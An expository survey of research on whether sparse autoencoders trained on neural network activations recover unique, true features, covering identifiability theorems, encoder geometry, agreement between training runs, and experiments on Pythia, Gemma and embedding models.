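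The 2019 theorem doesn't apply to this argument because labels carry information that the images alone don't. As evidence that such mixtures are linear in practice, Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline, whereas adding the raw pixels showed no such effect.

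Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that a plain sum of features can't capture everything a network represents. Adding "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent more than the four features.

They also concede that the classification theorem assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions. That rules out superposition, the case where the reply most depends on the theorem. Even where the right codes are recoverable, an SAE may not recover them, because its encoder computes them in a single simple step instead of searching for the best sparse code. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this shortcoming may explain why different SAEs learn different features, in which case a better encoder would help.

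In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for language models that predict the next token. They treat concepts as hidden discrete variables that generate the text. Under their conditions, the model's final representation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts given the text so far. One condition is that the text and its next token almost determine the concepts.

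The result supports linearity but not sparsity. The linear function takes one log probability for each combination of concept values, and a log probability is zero only if the combination is certain. Liu and colleagues suspect that sparsity alone may not separate the concepts. They trained linear classifiers for 27 two-valued concepts and found the SAE atom that best matched each one. The average correlation stayed below 0.8 for all four SAE designs they tested, on three sizes of the Pythia language model. The best-performing design had an extra term to capture dependence between concepts.

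### Structure in the data or variables in the network

These arguments concern the hidden variables behind the data, but a true feature is a variable that the network represents, and the two may differ. Critics of SAEs illustrate this with an imaginary network that draws animals. A user types "draw me a giraffe", and the first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these numbers alone. Given the right numbers, these layers would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none.

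An SAE trained on the later layers, using requests for many different animals, would probably learn an atom for "giraffe" and another for "elephant". A larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. The fifty attributes are all active for every animal, so an inductive bias toward sparse codes will tend to lead the SAE away from the true features it was supposed to identify.

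Even a unique dictionary may not contain the variables that the layers compute with. Suppose there are 1,000 animals, each with fixed attributes, and no animal's list of attributes is a multiple of another's. A dictionary with one atom per animal then has a spark above 2. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, it is the only dictionary of 1,000 atoms that reproduces the activations with one atom each. Every training run could therefore learn the same animal atoms and still miss those variables.

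Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods that decompose a network's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which help explain their statistics, rather than the features that the network's computations use. Different parts of a network might even use different variables, in which case no single dictionary would suit them all. For example, one part could work with "size" while another retrieves facts about cats.

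The best answer to the giraffe example is that a language model, unlike the animal-drawing network, performs a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so even attributes that are always active within one task are inactive for most text. A dictionary also has a limited number of atoms. It could represent animals with 1,000 specific atoms or with fifty attributes that are active together, and the fifty leave more atoms for everything else. An SAE would therefore plausibly find the attributes, but this isn't guaranteed, and a larger dictionary weakens the pressure to save atoms.

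Researchers have also roughly tested whether SAEs merely reflect the data. They trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70m, first as it was and then with its weights randomised. With random weights, most atoms showed no clear pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token such as "man". The atoms from the trained network looked much better, so what an SAE finds does depend on what the network has learned. Showing that the network computes with the variables the SAE finds would take a causal test like the one by Menon and colleagues.

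### Whether the assumptions are true

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general method for working out what a set of assumptions guarantees. The method is to list the transformations that keep the codes consistent with the assumptions about them, then list the transformations that a permitted decoder could cancel. Any transformation on both lists leaves the data unchanged, so no amount of data can remove the ambiguity it creates.

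Independent factors and an invertible decoder are not enough to rule out the scrambling function from Theorem 1. The stricter assumptions of linear ICA leave only reordering and rescaling, as does assuming codes with at most k active entries and a linear decoder whose spark is above 2k. Squires and Ravikumar point out that ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee because they don't enforce the spark condition, although one can check whether a dictionary meets it after training.

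All such guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. Squires and Ravikumar list the case where no permitted model matches the real activations as an open problem. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that such mismatches are common and compare their argument to Locatello et al.'s result. They show that the choice of encoder adds assumptions about the geometry of concepts to those of sparsity and linearity.

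In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, an atom is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. The atom therefore covers everything on one side of a flat boundary, and it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. JumpReLU encoders have the same limitation. A TopK encoder activates only the atoms with the k largest weights, so each atom covers a wedge of directions. This suits concepts that differ in direction, but using a fixed k means assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Real networks seem to violate this assumption. In earlier work, researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

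Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 if an atom is active on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that a line could not. SpaDE, a new design that measures distances from learned reference points, scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

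The tests show that an SAE can miss a concept because of its encoder alone, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models. Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to violate the older SAEs' assumptions, and designed SpaDE to handle those violations. Each point also belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas under the superposition hypothesis several features add up in a single activation. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and its designers don't claim it is always the best choice.

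### Using SAEs without uniqueness

Some interpretability researchers accept most of these criticisms and use SAEs anyway. They treat an SAE as a tool for exploring data, like a clustering algorithm, rather than as a way to discover the directions a network really uses. Its categories may have strange gaps and boundaries, but researchers can use them to form hypotheses about the network and then test those hypotheses with supervised methods. Leask et al. and Joshi et al. give similar practical advice.

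Uniqueness may matter little in some applications. For example, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies can learn to rely on gender. Researchers who know this can look for SAE atoms that seem to track gender and remove their influence, without labelled data that separates gender from occupation. The atoms only have to be roughly right. But deleting certain words from the text also worked well on this task, so this application is weak evidence that SAEs offer something simpler methods don't.

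The pragmatic view also gives up one of the original hopes for SAEs, which was to list everything a network represents and confirm that nothing on the list is dangerous. The list would have to be complete and reflect the network's own computation, and a tool for suggesting hypotheses does not ensure either.

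## Evidence on whether trained sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

Most of the evidence concerns statistical identifiability (agreement between runs) rather than structural identifiability (agreement with the true features), because the first is much easier to test. Researchers can retrain an SAE and compare the two sets of atoms, but they have no list of the network's true features to compare the atoms with.

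### What agreement between runs can show

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, as Nelson and colleagues point out. If every run ends within a distance ε of the truth, ignoring the order of the atoms, then no two runs can be more than 2ε apart. So when two runs produce very different dictionaries, at least one is wrong as a full account of the network's features, although many of its atoms may still be right.

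Agreement between runs can't establish that an SAE has found the true features without a further assumption about how the data arise, because every run could learn the same wrong atoms, as with the animal-drawing network. Disagreement between runs can still refute the claim.

### Conditions under which runs agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. They include the codes because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. In their first theorem, they construct a dictionary for which, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different atoms on some inputs.

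Two codes for the same activation need not share any atoms, although they shared one in the earlier example with three atoms in a plane. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), the activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Two runs could both learn exactly these four atoms and still have no active atom in common on this input. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

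The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

1. Both reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
2. Both dictionaries satisfy an approximate form of the restricted isometry property. The full property covers every small set of atoms, which is far too many to check. The approximate form covers only the sets that arise in practice, namely the atoms active on one input together with those active on another.
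3. Atoms occur in varied company. For each atom, there are two inputs on which it is active and no other active atom is shared.
4. Whenever a set of k atoms is active together, their weights vary enough to fill out a k-dimensional region.

The two dictionaries and their codes then match, up to order and sign, and the discrepancy between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's but allows for error. The atoms active on an input span a flat patch of activation space, and low error forces each patch in one SAE to lie close to a patch in the other. The proof then uses the intersections of these patches to match the atoms one by one.

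While checking the proof with the program Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original fourth condition was too weak and replaced it. They also say that the theorem concerns only agreement, and doesn't show that the shared dictionary is the true one or that the agreement would extend to data unlike the training data.

The formal version of the theorem allows an error of at most about 1% of an input's length when k = 40 and inputs have length 1. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, so a typical error was around 40% of the input's length. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, and whether such SAEs agree has to be tested by experiment.

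### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to a standard TopK SAE. The first keeps the k weights that are largest in absolute value, so that one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. A standard TopK SAE allows only positive weights, so it often learns both an atom and its near-opposite. The second change adds a penalty that pushes atoms likely to be active together towards right angles, as the isometry condition requires. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises the code five times.

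They tested each version on synthetic data, made from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Every SAE had 4,096 atoms and k = 40. To compare two runs, they paired the atoms one-to-one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. They then measured the overlap of active atoms as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

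| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Overlap of active atoms, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative weights | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the isometry penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

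On the synthetic data, where the directions were random and independent, the changes made an unstable method almost perfectly stable. Much of the instability had come from the encoder. With negative weights allowed, two runs learned similar dictionaries, but their active atoms had an overlap of only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues kept those dictionaries and computed the codes with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.914.

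The results on Pythia were different. For the standard SAE, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 atoms active on a typical input had their partners active in the other run. Allowing negative weights raised this to about 31. The five-step encoder, which had been decisive on synthetic data, gave the lowest error on Pythia but the worst agreement, at about 22 atoms. Lower error does not by itself make runs agree when the error is still far above the theorem's limit.

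The isometry penalty improved the dictionaries in that the search algorithm's overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.472, but the overlap from the SAE's own encoder fell. On the vision model DINOv2, by contrast, the version with the penalty had the highest overlap, 0.585 against 0.519 for the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes largely from training that doesn't reach the best solution, though they say the SAEs may be too small for the data.

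The gain in stability on Pythia did not bring the atoms closer to human-labelled concepts. In a standard test of how well a few atoms predict such concepts, the most stable version had an accuracy of 0.906, compared with 0.909 for the ordinary TopK SAE.

### Features that recur at every size

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's vectors are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and ask what SAEs would then find.

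Their first theorem assumes that every vector is an exact weighted sum of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M, with no negative weights. It also assumes that small sets of atoms are far from linearly dependent and that every combination of K atoms occurs with varied weights. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that meets the same condition on linear dependence and reproduces every vector exactly must use at least K atoms on some input. If it has fewer than M atoms, it must use at least 2K on some input. If it has M atoms and never uses more than K, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

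This extends Hillar and Sommer's result to rival dictionaries of other sizes, but it still doesn't cover the coloured shapes, where some combinations never occur. It also doesn't exclude rival dictionaries with more than M atoms that use K or more at a time.

Nobody knows how many features, M, a real network has, but M is probably much larger than the number of atoms in any SAE. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, for dictionaries with fewer than M atoms. If an SAE with m atoms uses the right K and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. The proof also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

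The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the guaranteed number.

The principle leads to predictions that researchers can check without knowing the true features. Atoms in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones, and SAEs trained on two different sets of texts should share the features that are common in both sets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on the vectors for 90 million texts.

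Peng and colleagues counted atoms from two SAEs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each atom only one match per pair of SAEs. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. When they compared the inputs on which atoms were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

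The comparison across training data used SAEs with 16,384 atoms and five selections of text, such as one with only datasets built from Wikipedia and another with only the rest. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match in an SAE trained on a different selection. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was never above 15% and was typically about 1%. However, PCA is a weak baseline because its directions must be at right angles and follow the order of their variance, so a modest change in the data can rotate many of them.

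Peng and colleagues also suggest why broad features seem to split into narrower ones as SAEs grow. In the Gemini SAE with 512 atoms, one atom was active on most words beginning with "a". At 2,048 atoms, there were separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the closest match to a general "a" atom was active on only 24% of the "ab" words. At 131,072 atoms, there was again a general atom, active on 95% of the "ab" words, alongside the specific ones. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms per input (k) as the largest, so the splitting may be due more to a small k than to the size of the dictionary.

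These results are evidence against SAE atoms being arbitrary, but atoms might also recur because SAEs of every size pick out patterns that are common in text, whether or not the network computes with them. About 11,000 atoms in the largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the largest Nemotron SAE that was active on much the same inputs. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share a set of basic features, but the overlap could equally reflect the texts that both models processed.

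The matching rule is also fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two atoms that both match a third could be at right angles to each other. Embedding vectors are the output of a model, and Peng and colleagues name the activations inside language models as a natural next test.

### Tests with known answers

Artificial data allow a direct test of structural identifiability. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from known features at right angles to one another and varied how many atoms an SAE could use. With five features, two of them active on average, an SAE allowed two active atoms per input learned all five. They then lowered the SAE's limit to an average of 1.8 active atoms and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it, mixing a feature that tended to occur with the others into the other features'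 atoms.

In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE limited to five active atoms had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Because the wrong dictionary has the lower training error, better optimisation would not help, and many runs could converge on the same mixed atoms.

For the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAEs predicted labelled concepts best with around 200 active atoms per input. Many publicly available SAEs use fewer than 100. The right number may differ for other models, but the k of 40 used by Nelson and colleagues and the range of 32 to 128 used by Peng and colleagues could well be too low.

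Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can have the lowest possible reconstruction error and still recover the features incorrectly, unless the features are so sparse that more than one is rarely active at a time. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. These two mostly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first.

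The example depends on its two atoms being opposite. Opposite atoms are linearly dependent, so they violate the spark condition, and no method could tell from the activation alone that both features were present. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, which had 40 active features in random directions, an SAE with a better encoder learned nearly the same dictionary every time. How far Cui and colleagues' result applies to a real network depends on how often opposing features are active together.

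With real language models, researchers can at least check atoms against concepts they have chosen and labelled. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller et al., December 2025) did this for concepts such as sentiment and tense. Individual atoms tended to track at most one concept, but changing an atom generally affected several concepts in the model's output, even when the SAE's training data contained the concepts in balanced combinations. An atom that tracks a single concept may therefore not let researchers change that concept alone.

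### The amount of training data

Some disagreement between SAEs may come from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's test for shared atoms to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

For one common SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, a variant of TopK, the proportion of shared atoms rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For older ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the atoms have stopped changing. But the reference is a single training run, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between runs that more data would not remove.

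### Where the two main studies agree and differ

Nelson and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both find that SAEs repeatedly recover much of the same structure, but that a substantial part changes. Both also find that atoms with similar directions don't always have similar activity. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAEs, 73% of atoms recurred when judged by direction and 60% when judged by activity. In Nelson and colleagues' standard SAEs on Pythia, the paired directions had an average similarity of 0.813, but only a little over half of the active atoms corresponded.

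The two studies' figures can't be compared directly. Nelson and colleagues repeated the same training on a small language model and a vision model, with 4,096 atoms each time, and averaged similarity over all pairs of atoms. Peng and colleagues varied the size of the SAE or its training text, used much larger embedding models, and counted the atoms whose similarity was above a threshold. Average similarity can be 0.8 even when many pairs fall below 0.7.

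Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with a suitable k to recover more of the stable features. Nelson and colleagues instead changed the SAE's design, and still found large disagreements on real activations. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds is compatible with Peng and colleagues' results, though it seems to count against scaling. A large SAE could contain nearly all the common features that a small one finds, plus a long tail of rare ones that changes from run to run. The number of stable atoms would then grow with dictionary size while their share of the dictionary fell.
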